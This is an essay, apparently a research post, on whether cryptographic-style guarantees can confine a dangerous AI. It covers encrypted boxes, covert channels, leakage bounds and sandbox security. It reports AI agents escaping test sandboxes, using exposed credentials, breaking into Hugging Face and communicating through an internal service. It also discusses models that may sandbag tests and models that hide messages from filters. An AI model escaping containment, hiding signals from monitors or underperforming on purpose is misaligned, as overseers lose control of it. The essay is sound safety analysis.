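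Both versions of the box also assume that the operators start with a dangerous program that nobody has run yet. In 2010, Christiano imagined someone arriving with the finished design of an AI. But developers now train AI systems, which means running the model an enormous number of times and adjusting it after each batch of examples. If the model might become dangerous during training, it would also have to be trained inside the box. If the box runs programs 20,000 times slower, a training run that normally lasts one month would take more than 1,600 years on the same hardware.

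## What counts as an escape: leaked information and harm

Christiano's reduction applies only until the operators decrypt an answer. To judge the answer as a cryptographer would, they need a winning condition for the AI, and there are four obvious candidates. The AI could win by having any detectable effect on the outside, by changing anything that outsiders see on the system (which would violate a property called noninterference), by getting more than n bits out, or by causing harm. People want to prevent harm, but the other three conditions are much easier to define, so it would help if one of them could serve as a proxy for harm.

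### Two conditions that forbid an answer

Every running computer has detectable effects, because it draws power and gives off heat. Christiano's version of the condition therefore requires only that the computer behave as it would with a harmless program inside. An AI confined this strictly is useless, because even learning whether it had solved a problem would mean detecting a difference. The confinement might still be worthwhile as a precaution if someone was going to run the AI anyway.

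Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for systems that several people or programs share. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let p(w) be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. If out(w, u) is what user u sees after the sequence w, noninterference requires that

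out(w, u) = out(p(w), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in the second group.

Suppose an AI and an outsider share a printer. The AI sends a document, and the outsider checks the queue and sees "1" job waiting. If the AI had sent nothing, the outsider would have seen "0", so the AI interferes even if nobody reads the document. The definition thus covers covert channels like Lampson's locked files. Because it applies to every sequence of commands, it requires no assumption about the AI's strategy, just as cryptographers make none about an attacker's. Engineers can prove by induction over the commands that a system meets the definition. SRI, the institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, reports that the theory has been quite successful in military systems, where users with a high security clearance must not affect what users with a lower one see.

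The details of the definition still matter. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the noninterference specifications of a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that complicate what the proofs imply for security.

The definition is also very strict. A password checker violates it, because a person whose guess is refused learns that the guess was wrong. If the two groups are the AI and its operators, noninterference rules out any answer that depends on what the AI does. Goguen and Meseguer allow exceptions, such as a policy that lets two groups communicate only through a chosen set of commands. Such a policy is close to the usual meaning of confinement, where the operators block everything except the permitted outputs, but it doesn't restrict what the AI sends through those outputs.

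Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages in making a system secure: working out what a community needs, expressing those needs as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They write that only the proof is purely mathematical. With AI, the difficulty begins at the second stage, because operators need answers that do no harm and nobody has a formal requirement for that.

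### Why a limit on bits need not limit harm

A limit of n bits looks like a reasonable compromise, because it allows an answer and n can be small. Lampson made a similar suggestion for channels that nobody could close. The case that Schroeder de Witt makes against relying on such a limit, in a note of June 2026, starts from Lampson's customer, service and bill, and adds four premises:

1. The routine that calculates the bill is buried in a complicated proprietary program, so the customer cannot certify it, run it or replace it.
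2. The customer can tell whether a bill is roughly plausible but not whether it is exactly right. The customer can therefore no longer fix the bill in advance, and the only guarantee left is that the leak cannot exceed the capacity of one bill times the number of bills.
3. The service and its owner can both reason, and they share knowledge about the world. Some choices therefore stand out to both of them without any discussion. Game theorists call these Schelling points.
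4. Some fact about the customer takes very little information to state and would do great damage if it got out. Both the service and the owner know this.

The service then doesn't need to tell the owner which fact it is sending, because both would pick the same one. The bill only has to carry the value. Suppose the customer's record is 10,000 bits long and each bill can leak one bit. A single bill then leaks 0.01% of the record, but that bit may be all the owner wanted to know. For example, an even number of cents could mean that the customer is likely to default on a loan, and an odd number that the customer is not.

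This could be seen as ordinary data compression, which the classical theory already allows for, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that the capacity limit still holds. He argues that people wrongly infer a limit on harm from it because they tacitly assume the sender won't use its few bits on the most damaging fact. He thinks this assumption is safe for an ordinary program, which would be no more likely to leak a credit score than any other fragment of the record. That seems to trust ordinary programs too much, because Lampson's customer distrusted the service's owner, who could have had the program written to leak the credit score. Unlike such a program, reasoning agents can choose which fact to leak after seeing the data, without agreeing on a code beforehand, so an inspector has no leaking routine to find.

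Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which makes it valid again to infer a limit on harm from a limit on leakage:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too little knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact, meaning the average number of bits needed to report it.

Relying on the first condition for AI requires an assumption about the adversary's strategy, which cryptographers refuse to make. The second condition is hard to meet when the receiver is a human reader, because the AI and the reader must share a language for the answer to be useful.

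The third condition is easy to meet when harm takes a large volume of data. A model the size of Llama 3 8B would have to send 128 billion bits to copy itself out, which would take about four years at 1,000 bits a second, so limiting the rate does protect against this. The condition is much harder to meet when the harm depends on a single fact. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of one bit, and a diagnosis that applies to one customer in a hundred has only 0.08 bits. Even a channel slightly below the limit would let the receiver guess better than before. Schroeder de Witt therefore concludes that operators would have to remove the channel almost entirely in such cases.

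### What researchers already knew about leaks and damage

Researchers in quantitative information flow, which measures how much a program reveals about a secret, had already found that leaks of similar size can do very different damage. They first used Shannon's measure, the average reduction in uncertainty. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) recounts an example that the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith used against it. A program holds a secret number of, say, 64 bits. If the number is divisible by 8, the program publishes it, and otherwise it publishes a 1. It reveals the whole secret one time in eight, but its average leak is only about 8.2 bits. A program that always published the last 9 bits would leak more by this measure, yet an attacker would have only one chance in 2^55 of guessing the rest.

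Later researchers built the attacker's interests into the measurement. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) uses a gain function, which assigns a value to each guess depending on the actual secret. It can reward an attacker for guessing part of the secret, or some property of it. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a system with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, that reveals the password of one user picked at random. For an attacker who wants all the passwords, the chance of success rises from 2^-10,000 to 2^-9,990, which is still practically zero. For an attacker who wants any one password, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, so the leak is 10 bits in each case.

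A theorem from this literature explains why the factor is the same for both attackers. If no gain is negative, a channel that carries at most n bits can multiply an attacker's expected gain by at most 2^n, whatever the attacker wants and already knows. A one-bit channel can therefore at most double the chance of a correct guess. For a fact with even odds, that raises the chance from 50% to 100%, which is why a single bit is enough in Schroeder de Witt's argument.

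The same reasoning gives a limit on harm. If n random bits sent in place of the AI's n-bit message would lead to harm with probability q, then the AI's message leads to harm with probability at most 2^n × q. This is because the worst the AI can do is always send the most harmful message, which random bits would match with probability 1/2^n. With a 10-bit message and a q of one in a billion, the limit is about one in a million. But if even one of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit messages is disastrous, q is about one in a million and the limit rises to certainty. To rely on this limit, the operators would have to know that q is extremely small, which requires knowing what almost every message would do.

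A clear advantage of a limit on bits for AI is that nobody has to list the secrets. The cryptographer Cynthia Dwork imagined someone who knows only that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of Lithuanian women's heights would reveal Turing's height to that person, even though he is not in it. Alvim and colleagues prove that a channel's capacity also limits such indirect leaks, whatever connections anyone discovers later.

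Schroeder de Witt credits earlier work with measuring leaks by their value to an adversary and with studying strategic attackers. *Information Leakage Games*, for example, treats leakage as the payoff in a contest where attacker and defender both choose strategies. He says the strategic confinement problem differs because these models specify in advance what each piece of information is worth, whereas reasoning agents can pick out the most damaging fact themselves. This is only partly right, because Alvim and colleagues also calculate the worst case over all gain functions, for defenders who don't know what an attacker will value.

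The worst-case increase in an attacker's gain, measured as a difference rather than a ratio, is well defined only if the possible gains fall within a fixed range. To apply this calculation to a dangerous AI, someone would first have to decide how bad the worst outcome could be.

### The arithmetic of permitted outputs

Suppose the operators ask an AI for a railway timetable and a program checks that no trains collide. If ten of the trains could each use either of two platforms without causing a collision, 2^10 = 1,024 timetables would pass. The AI can choose any of them, so it can send a 10-bit message in the platform numbers. The checker can't prevent this, even if it runs under encryption, because all of these timetables are valid.

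The operators could read every possible message in advance and decide whether each would be safe to receive. This table shows how long that would take one person working nonstop at one minute per message.

| Permitted output | Possible messages | Bits | Time to vet them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| One of the valid timetables | 1,024 | 10 | 17 hours |
| Any 20-bit message | 1,048,576 | 20 | 2 years |
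| Any ten lower-case letters | 141 trillion | 47 | 270 million years |

At a minute per message, a hundred people reading nonstop could get through the 20-bit list in about a week. But each extra bit doubles the work, and a minute is not long to work out what a message might lead to. In practice, the operators would leave most of a 20-bit list unread. Software could check the list faster, but only for harms that someone had already defined.

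Even when an AI can give only a one-bit answer, the operators have to allow for the possibility that it is lying. If they ask whether a drug is safe, the word "yes" is harmless to read, but a false "yes" could kill patients. They have vetted both possible answers properly only if they could accept the consequences of either being false. One-bit answers therefore suit questions where a wrong answer only wastes some time, such as which of two approaches to a problem to try first.

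The operators also have to count everything the AI can vary. If it can answer yes, answer no or refuse to answer, it has three possible messages, or about 1.6 bits. If it can also choose which second to answer in during a 1,024-second period, that adds 10 bits, which is a good reason to release answers at a fixed time. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry as much information as one 20-bit message, and the operators would have to vet the combinations, since two answers that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

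### When only one answer can pass

Christiano's question about the two prime factors of a 600-digit number leaves the AI no choice of answer. According to Alvim and colleagues, a channel with only one possible output satisfies noninterference and has a capacity of zero bits. In Shannon's terms, the factors carry no new information because the number already determines them, but they can still be useful to the operators because finding them could take more computing time than anyone has.

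The AI can still leak information by withholding answers, and the leak can add up over many questions. With 20 questions, the AI could send 20 bits by choosing which to answer. If the operators stopped at the first failure, it could choose only which question to fail on, if any. That leaves 21 possibilities, or about 4.4 bits. If the operators released either all 20 answers or none, it could send only one bit.

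Some questions with many good answers can be turned into questions with one. The operators could ask for the valid timetable that uses the lowest platform numbers, with a fixed rule for ties, and require a proof that no other valid timetable ranks ahead of it. The program would check the proof, and the operators would decrypt only the timetable. For a theorem, they could release only the checker's verdict that a valid proof exists and withhold the proof itself, because the AI would have a large choice of wording and method in writing it. If the checker is sound, the AI can't use the verdict to lie.

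A unique answer can still do harm if the question is dangerous. If the large number were a bank's public key, its factors would let anyone work out the bank's private key, even though the AI had no choice about what to say. Uniqueness therefore prevents harm only if the checker is correct, the AI can't gain much by withholding answers, and the operators are willing to let people know the true answer. People can judge the last condition from the question before they run the AI.

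### A security game for harm

Many of the questions people most want to ask a powerful AI, such as how to treat a disease, have many acceptable answers and no program that can check them. A security game for these questions has to refer to harm directly. Villa and colleagues published such a game in March 2026. They describe any AI system as an "AIOracle" with two phases, one that turns data into a model and one that turns a prompt and its context into a result. Their condition for helpfulness and harmlessness is a predicate φ that takes the prompt, context and result and returns 1 or 0.

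Since no program can compute φ, the paper assumes it without defining it and leaves its content to whoever sets the system's objectives. If a developer wanted a model to teach that elephants can fly, φ would accept an answer that says so.

In the completeness game, nobody attacks, and a system is p-complete if its results satisfy φ with probability at least p for any feasible procedure that generates the prompts. In the security game, an attacker may have powers such as seeing the finished model, tampering with its training data and choosing its prompts. The attacker wins if the result fails φ, except by trivial means such as training the model on a falsehood and then asking about it. The attacker's advantage is its success rate minus (1 − p), the failure rate allowed without an attack. If p is 98%, the allowed failure rate is 2%, so an attacker that makes the system fail 5% of the time has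 an advantage of 3 percentage points.

The main theorem concerns a system made of two modules, one that proposes results and one that accepts or rejects them. If the first is complete and secure for one part of φ, such as usefulness, and the second is complete and secure at judging another part, such as harmlessness, then the combination is complete and secure for both. The proof turns any attack on the combination into an attack on one of the modules, and the modules' failure rates add up. If each module fails at most 1% of the time in ordinary use, and an attacker can raise each failure rate by at most one percentage point, the combined system fails at most 4% of the time under attack.

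The theorem shows how to combine modules that work, but it doesn't show that such modules exist. Villa and colleagues discuss a 2025 proof by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, some harmful outputs will get past any efficient filter. In that construction, a malicious model hides a secret message in its results. The filter can't detect the message, but whatever determines harm responds to it. Villa and colleagues correctly reply that this would contradict their notion of completeness, but that means their theorem rules out the most worrying case by assumption.

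Another of their results needs no such assumption about φ, because it concerns a task with clear right answers, telling cats from dogs. It assumes a strict kind of privacy, under which someone who examines the trained classifier can guess which of two versions of one training example went into it with only a small advantage over chance, ε. Suppose someone takes n correctly labelled pictures and swaps the labels one at a time, until every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". Each swap can change the chance of a given answer by at most 2ε, so all n swaps can change it by at most 2nε. But if the classifier treats the labels as interchangeable names, swapping them all turns an accuracy of a into 1 − a. The difference, 2a − 1, is therefore at most 2nε, and a is at most 1/2 + nε. With about a million pictures and an ε of 2^-40, the classifier is right at most 50.0001% of the time. As with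 an AI that has no detectable effect, a cryptographic level of secrecy leaves almost nothing useful. A weaker guarantee avoids the conflict, since with 1,000 pictures and an ε of 1/1,000, the formula allows any accuracy up to 100%.

These results make a reasonable case for the formalism. It lets researchers prove that two goals conflict, and it makes the assumptions behind a design easier to find. In the Conseca system, for example, one language model plans an agent's actions and another writes the security policy that limits them. Villa and colleagues point out that the design assumes the policy writer is secure, although the policy writer is open to the same kinds of attack as the planner. For a narrow task, a designer can also replace φ with a real test, such as multiplying two proposed factors together.

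For general questions, though, nobody can work out who has won the game. The stream cipher's reduction works only because anyone can compare Eve's guess with the coin. When φ is not computable, a reduction can't use such a comparison, and researchers can measure an attacker's advantage only by asking people to judge the results. Villa and colleagues prove that a whole system is secure if its parts are, but their argument doesn't connect harm to any problem that people believe is hard to solve.

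## Who the adversary is and what it can do

The operators need an adversary model for the AI, whichever winning condition they choose. In cryptography, the adversary model makes the attacker's cleverness irrelevant, but only because it limits the attacker's computation, access and knowledge. A confined AI has a clear limit on its computation, but its access is much harder to define.

### How cryptographers can ignore cleverness

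A cryptographic security claim covers every algorithm an attacker could run within the stated limits, including any that a clever attacker would pick. The bound on Eve's advantage as an eavesdropper on the stream cipher is therefore the same whether she is a student or a superintelligence.

An AI fits the definition of an adversary as an algorithm better than a person does, since it is already a program and its operators know what hardware it runs on. *Formal Models for Cryptography* raises the possibility that a person could break a system through judgment and intuition that no algorithm captures, but sets the question aside as philosophical because modern ciphers are so complex that attackers have to automate their attacks.

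Eve is limited in her access as well as in the number of steps she can take. Even in stronger versions of the game, where she can have any ciphertext decrypted except the one she is trying to read, the rules fix the form of each query and answer. She also doesn't know the key, though cryptographers assume that she knows everything else, including the full design of the cipher. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, from which *The Adversarial Computation* concludes that security should rely solely on the secrecy of the private key.

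The guarantee depends on all of these limits. Eve could try every key if she had unlimited steps, and she wouldn't need to break the cipher if she had a microphone in the sender's office.

### Computation is the easy limit

A confined AI has only the computers its operators give it, so the operators can calculate from the hardware the most computation it can do. Eight chips performing 10^15 operations a second each would perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year, or about 2^78, which is within Eve's limit of 2^80.

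A cautious operator would also count the computation that went into training, because a model may carry useful results from it. The largest training runs take on the order of 10^27 operations, which 100,000 such chips could do in just under four months. This is about 2^90, a thousand times Eve's budget, so a cipher that was safe only up to 2^80 steps would be a poor choice. But a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Even if every training operation could test a key, the run would cover only one in 340 billion. If that margin ever seemed too small, designers could switch to 256-bit keys, which would multiply the attacker's work by another 3.4 × 10^38 while adding little computation for the user. These figures assume that the attacker has to try keys one by one, and only a hardness assumption can rule out a faster method.

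The limit holds only while the AI stays on the operators' machines, because if they lose control of what it can access, they also lose control of how much computation it can use. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test sandbox in July 2026 then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the agents used many temporary virtual computers and moved their coordinating infrastructure from one online service to another.

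A limit on steps also stops only attacks that need a great many steps. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. With 2 × 10^19 operations, or about 2^64, it could write 100 million tokens, as much text as several hundred novels. That is far too few operations to break a 128-bit key by brute force, but enough to check a million-line program for mistakes several times. Operators who cut the AI's computation far enough to prevent this would probably also make it useless for any demanding work.

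### What the AI must not know

Kerckhoffs's principle is a pessimistic assumption about most human attackers but a realistic one about AI. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen the manual for its own container software, and perhaps the source code. Operators can still rely on secrets they generate at random after training. An attacker's chance of guessing a random 128-bit password on the first try is 2^-128, however intelligent the attacker is.

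Most containers also depend on a different kind of ignorance, because they have flaws that nobody has found yet. Anyone who reasons well enough can find these flaws in the code, and because they were not chosen at random, there is no way to calculate the chance that a given attacker will. An AI can also work out facts about the outside world by reasoning. According to Booth, the OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material related to their test.

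Random secrets can leak, too. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the agents used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed. A password restricts an AI only if the AI can't reach a copy of it, so the limit on knowledge, like the limit on computation, depends on the limit on access.

### Nobody can list everything the AI can do

The list of permitted queries in a cryptographic game is complete because the game's designers decided what exists in it. Each query is a mathematical function that returns an answer and has no other effect. When a program on a real computer makes a permitted request, other programs run, and they may do things nobody intended.

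The Linux operating system offers programs more than 300 kinds of request, known as system calls. Even ignoring the details of each call, a program can choose among about 6 × 10^24 sequences of ten. Goguen and Meseguer's proofs by induction can cover all of them, but only with a correct description of what every call does. For real systems, producing that description is a bigger difficulty than the number of sequences.

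Models in OpenAI's test sandbox were supposed to have only limited access to an internal service for downloading approved software. OpenAI reports that agents were already using this service in May to communicate with one another, which nobody had expected, and that in July they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it. "Download approved software" accurately described the service's purpose but left out much of what it could do. In April 2026, Anthropic had reported that an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model gained broad internet access after being instructed in a test to try to escape a sandbox. According to Anthropic, the model then published details of the escape without being asked, but showed no ability to reach the separate system that held its parameters.

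Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to the download service. Khlaaf has audited systems like those used in nuclear plants, where engineers often physically disconnect systems from the internet. Her criticism is fair, and the July escape is not evidence that a disconnected machine would have failed. Disconnecting the machine removes a large part of the list, but it leaves whatever the AI can do through the physical effects of its hardware and through the people who bring it data and read its answers.

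In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI agents, which are models that act by using software tools. They explain that a provable defence generally starts from a security assumption, such as a hardness assumption or a trusted computing base that the attacker can't tamper with. For AI agents, they write, "it is unclear what the security assumption could be".

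Much of their argument is about access. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs, because the app has a fixed set of jobs and other people can inspect its code. An agent has no fixed program. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent then needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Something has to work these out from an ordinary English sentence, while the agent's memory may contain text from untrusted sources.

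It is also unclear where to enforce such a policy. An agent that uses a web browser acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about individual clicks makes little sense. ceLLMate, a sandbox for these agents, instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, because those show what a click would do. This is a good way to shorten the list for one kind of agent, but it relies on information from the people who build the websites.

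Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that in many agent systems the model itself is part of the trusted computing base, although its behaviour is probabilistic. If a model acting as a guard correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker with 500 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one past it. This objection matters less for confinement, where the designers distrust the model from the start, but it applies again if they use a second model to watch the first. Christodorescu and colleagues also want guarantees against attackers with unlimited computing power, which confinement doesn't need provided the AI stays on the operators' hardware.

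Engineers can make real progress without a complete list. Progent, a system that applies explicit rules to each use of a tool, cut the success rate of attacks in tests from 41.2% to as little as 2.2%. But 2.2% is about 2^-5.5 and covers only the attacks that the testers tried, whereas cryptographers aim for something like 2^-40 against every attack within the limits.

Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof about a program, covers every input. In *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, Blain (2026) argues that developers should verify sandbox software before they put a capable model inside it. In one example, a program reserves memory for n items of 16 bytes each and stores the total as a 32-bit number, which wraps round to zero at 2^32. A very large n can produce a small total, so the program reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. If the program first rejects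 every n above 2^28 − 1, the total can't exceed 2^32 − 16, and an automatic solver can prove that it never wraps round. Blain's proofs cover short pieces of code like this one, but not the rest of the program or how it is compiled. Each proof rules out one flaw that the AI might have exploited, but developers still don't know how many others there are.

### Ciphers that people trust without a proof

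A defender of containers could reply that cryptographers don't always hold themselves to this standard. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's internet traffic, but no reduction connects its security to an older hard problem. People trust it because researchers have tried publicly to break it since the late 1990s and haven't found a practical attack. In 2011, researchers found a way to recover a 128-bit key in about 2^126 steps, which is roughly four times faster than trying every key but still far too slow to be practical. The defender could argue that years of failed attacks should also be enough to justify trusting a container.

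Failed attacks on AES are unusually good evidence of its security because its design is public and has not changed since the US government adopted it in 2001. An attack that failed in 2005 is still evidence about the cipher people use today. Failed attacks on a container are weaker evidence because its operating system, container software and many settings change with updates, and an update that fixes one flaw can introduce another. Much container software is public, but AI companies rarely publish the details of their internal sandboxes. They could freeze a small standard container, publish it and invite everyone to attack it, much as the US government did with the candidates for AES. That would produce better evidence, but each successful attack would require a change to the design, and some of the earlier evidence would no longer apply.

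It also helps that anyone can test an idea for attacking AES on a laptop, millions of times a second, and that the cipher on the laptop is the same function as the one that protects a bank. Cryptanalysts can attack weakened versions to see how much margin is left. The 128-bit version of AES scrambles the data in ten rounds, so an attack that works on six or seven rounds but no more leaves a margin of three or four.

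Containers do fairly well here because testers can run thousands of copies at once. But the copies may lack the most important features of the real setting. Anthropic writes that its automated audits could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where early versions of Mythos Preview had behaved recklessly. When the company first used those versions internally, it did not know how much risk they posed. Containers also have nothing like a cipher's rounds, so a tester who fails to break one learns little about how close the attack came.

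When cryptanalysts find a weakness in a cipher, users often have years to replace it before anyone can exploit it. Replacing it doesn't protect old messages, which an eavesdropper may have recorded and can decrypt later. The sandbox escapes that companies have reported were also recoverable, and Booth describes the immediate consequences of the July incident as limited. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to patch each escape route it discovers, but that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Patching is reasonable while each escape does limited damage, but a container for an AI that could do irreversible harm would have to work the first time.

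The biggest difference is who has tried to break the system. The people who failed to break AES include many of the world's best cryptanalysts. An intelligence agency may know more than they do, but probably not enough to make their failures worthless as evidence. AI systems now look for attacks too. Only people and older models have tried and failed to break a new model's container. If the new model is better at finding flaws than all of them, their failures are weak evidence that the container will hold it. The only attacker of the right strength is the model itself, and to test with it, the testers have to run it inside a container they don't yet trust.

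### Why a capability test gives only a lower bound

Developers could try to avoid this problem by measuring the model's abilities and showing that it isn't good enough to escape. This requires an upper bound on what the model can do, but a test gives only a lower bound. Completing a task shows that the model has at least the ability the task requires, while failing shows only that it couldn't complete the task with the instructions, tools and budget it was given. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) warned against treating failure at one token budget as proof that no flaw exists. A model announced soon afterwards escaped at least once on every task in the paper's benchmark.

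A model may also fail tests on purpose. This would make the measured bound lower than its true ability, and the testers might not notice. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview and found evidence that, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. That doesn't show that the model held anything back.

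Models' abilities also change quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so a container that holds this year's models has not been tested against models as capable as next year's.

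Designers can keep a cipher ahead of growth of this kind by lengthening its key, but nobody knows how to add a comparable margin to a container. If training runs also doubled in size every 3.6 months, they would take more than 11 years to grow from 2^90 operations to 2^128, which would leave plenty of time to move to a longer key.

Measuring the strongest models is also becoming harder. Once a model completes the hardest tasks in a test, its score no longer shows how much more it could do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. Some of the most capable models are also not public. OpenAI attributes most of the activity in the July break-in to a research model that it used only internally. Evaluators given access inside a company can't always share what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment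 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. The public therefore knows much less about how strong the attacker is than about attacks on AES.

Some critics think that tests exaggerate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work because a computer has to be able to grade them pass or fail. It relies partly on companies' published figures on their own use of AI. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which is still far below what a time horizon of 27 hours would suggest.

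This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of how soon AI will do researchers' jobs, but it is less reassuring about confinement. An escape is more like the test tasks than like messy research, because the AI can usually tell whether it has reached the internet. An attacker can also try again, and an agent that succeeds 46% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 95% of the time.

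For the same reason, a guard needs to know what the model could manage once in a great many attempts, which a time horizon based on a 50% success rate doesn't measure. Testing is a slow way to find out. If a model fails all 1,000 independent attempts to escape, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of success is below about 0.3% per attempt. To lower that bound to 2^-40, they would need about 3.3 trillion failures, with the model really trying each time.

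## Hardness assumptions when AI does the codebreaking

Christiano's box avoids most of the trouble with testing containers, because its safety depends on a lattice problem that anyone can write down and try to solve. The confined AI never has a chance to attack that problem, but AI systems outside the box do, and during 2026 they became good at codebreaking. People trust hardness assumptions largely because human mathematicians have failed to refute them, but that failure may be poor evidence that a stronger attacker would also fail.

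### What makes an assumption good

A hardness assumption should concern a problem precise enough that everyone agrees on what counts as solving it. Most modern FHE relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving a set of equations that are all slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 5 and y = 11, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. Then 3x + 7y = 92 and 2x + 5y = 65, and school algebra recovers x as 5 × 92 − 7 × 65 = 5. If small random errors change the totals to 93 and 64, the same algebra gives 5 × 93 − 7 × 64 = 17, because it multiplies the errors along with everything else.

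With two unknowns, an attacker could still test all 9,409 possible pairs against a few more equations. With several hundred unknowns, there are too many combinations to test, and the algebra magnifies the errors until they hide the answer. Geometrically, the attacker is looking for the lattice point closest to a given point in hundreds of dimensions.

The problem also needs a size that users can increase with little extra work while making attacks much harder. Doubling the number of unknowns in LWE roughly quadruples the size of the user's table of coefficients, but it roughly squares the number of steps in the best known attacks, so an attack that took 2^100 steps would take about 2^200.

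Certain lattice problems also come with a guarantee that RSA and AES lack. Users pick their keys at random, and a problem that is hard in its worst cases might be easy in most random ones. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of which assumptions might survive a major quantum attack on lattices, describes reductions showing that anyone who could solve random instances of certain LWE problems could also solve the hardest instances of a related lattice problem.

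But a reduction from one unproved problem to another doesn't show that either is hard. For evidence of hardness, cryptographers rely on years of failed public attempts to solve them.

### What years of failure are worth

A commenter on Christiano's 2010 post assumed that the box used the encryption in PGP, a program for private email. The commenter worried that an AI with access to the world's number theory might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and then decrypt everyone's messages. Another commenter replied that such a proof would not provide a fast way to factor large numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026), but the proof does not provide a method of factoring.

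Christiano answered that FHE used a lattice problem, very different from factoring, but conceded that the complaint applied to lattices too, because nobody knew that the problem was hard, "just that we haven't been able to solve it". Since the operators control the code of the program they are confining, he hoped researchers might eventually be able to prove a box secure without any assumption, long before anyone proved that P differs from NP.

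When human researchers fail to find a fast way to solve a problem, there may be no fast method, the method may be too difficult for people to find, or too few people may have looked. Long study by many experts makes the last explanation less likely, but it can't distinguish between the first two, and a stronger attacker would succeed in the second case.

Many ciphers may remain unbroken because people have put too little effort into attacking them. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that too few people have ever studied the problems behind public-key encryption to be certain that no good attacks remain, even on RSA. Green is more confident about ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one key, because their designers can make them messy and hard to analyze. A public-key system needs a tidy mathematical object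 with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, and people have found only a handful of these.

FHE falls on the more exposed side of this division. The operators of Christiano's box encrypt everything themselves, so they don't need a public key. They still can't rely on an assumption as messy as the security of AES, because any FHE scheme can be turned into a public-key one. Its owner can publish a batch of encrypted bits for other people to combine into new encrypted messages.

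### Schemes that fell

Even before AI was involved, long review could give people false confidence in a scheme. SIKE was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for encryption that would withstand quantum computers. It had reached the fourth round when the cryptographers Castryck and Decru broke it in 2022, with an attack that Anthropic says takes an hour on a laptop. Their attack used extra information that the two parties exchange in SIKE. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that the attack did not show that the general problem behind SIKE is easy, so other schemes that use it survived. SIKE depended on a more specialised assumption than the one people had studied longest, a risk Katz and Lindell warn about.

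HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme, was in the third round of a later NIST competition when Claude Mythos Preview attacked it in 2026. In 2025, researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow a faster attack, but nobody knew of such a symmetry until Mythos Preview found one. One of its agents had rejected the idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work. The person supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. According to Anthropic, expert reviewers had missed the attack for two years, and finding, developing and checking it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

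Anthropic says the number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small test version, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. (*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* points out that the technical paper's table starts from 2^62.) For the larger versions, Straznickas and Weis (2026) report even larger reductions in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by a factor of 2^42 for HAWK-512 and 2^106 for HAWK-1024. They also recovered a complete HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server.

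| Target | Best attack before | Best attack after | What the attack leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | Still impractical to attack |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | Still impractical to attack |
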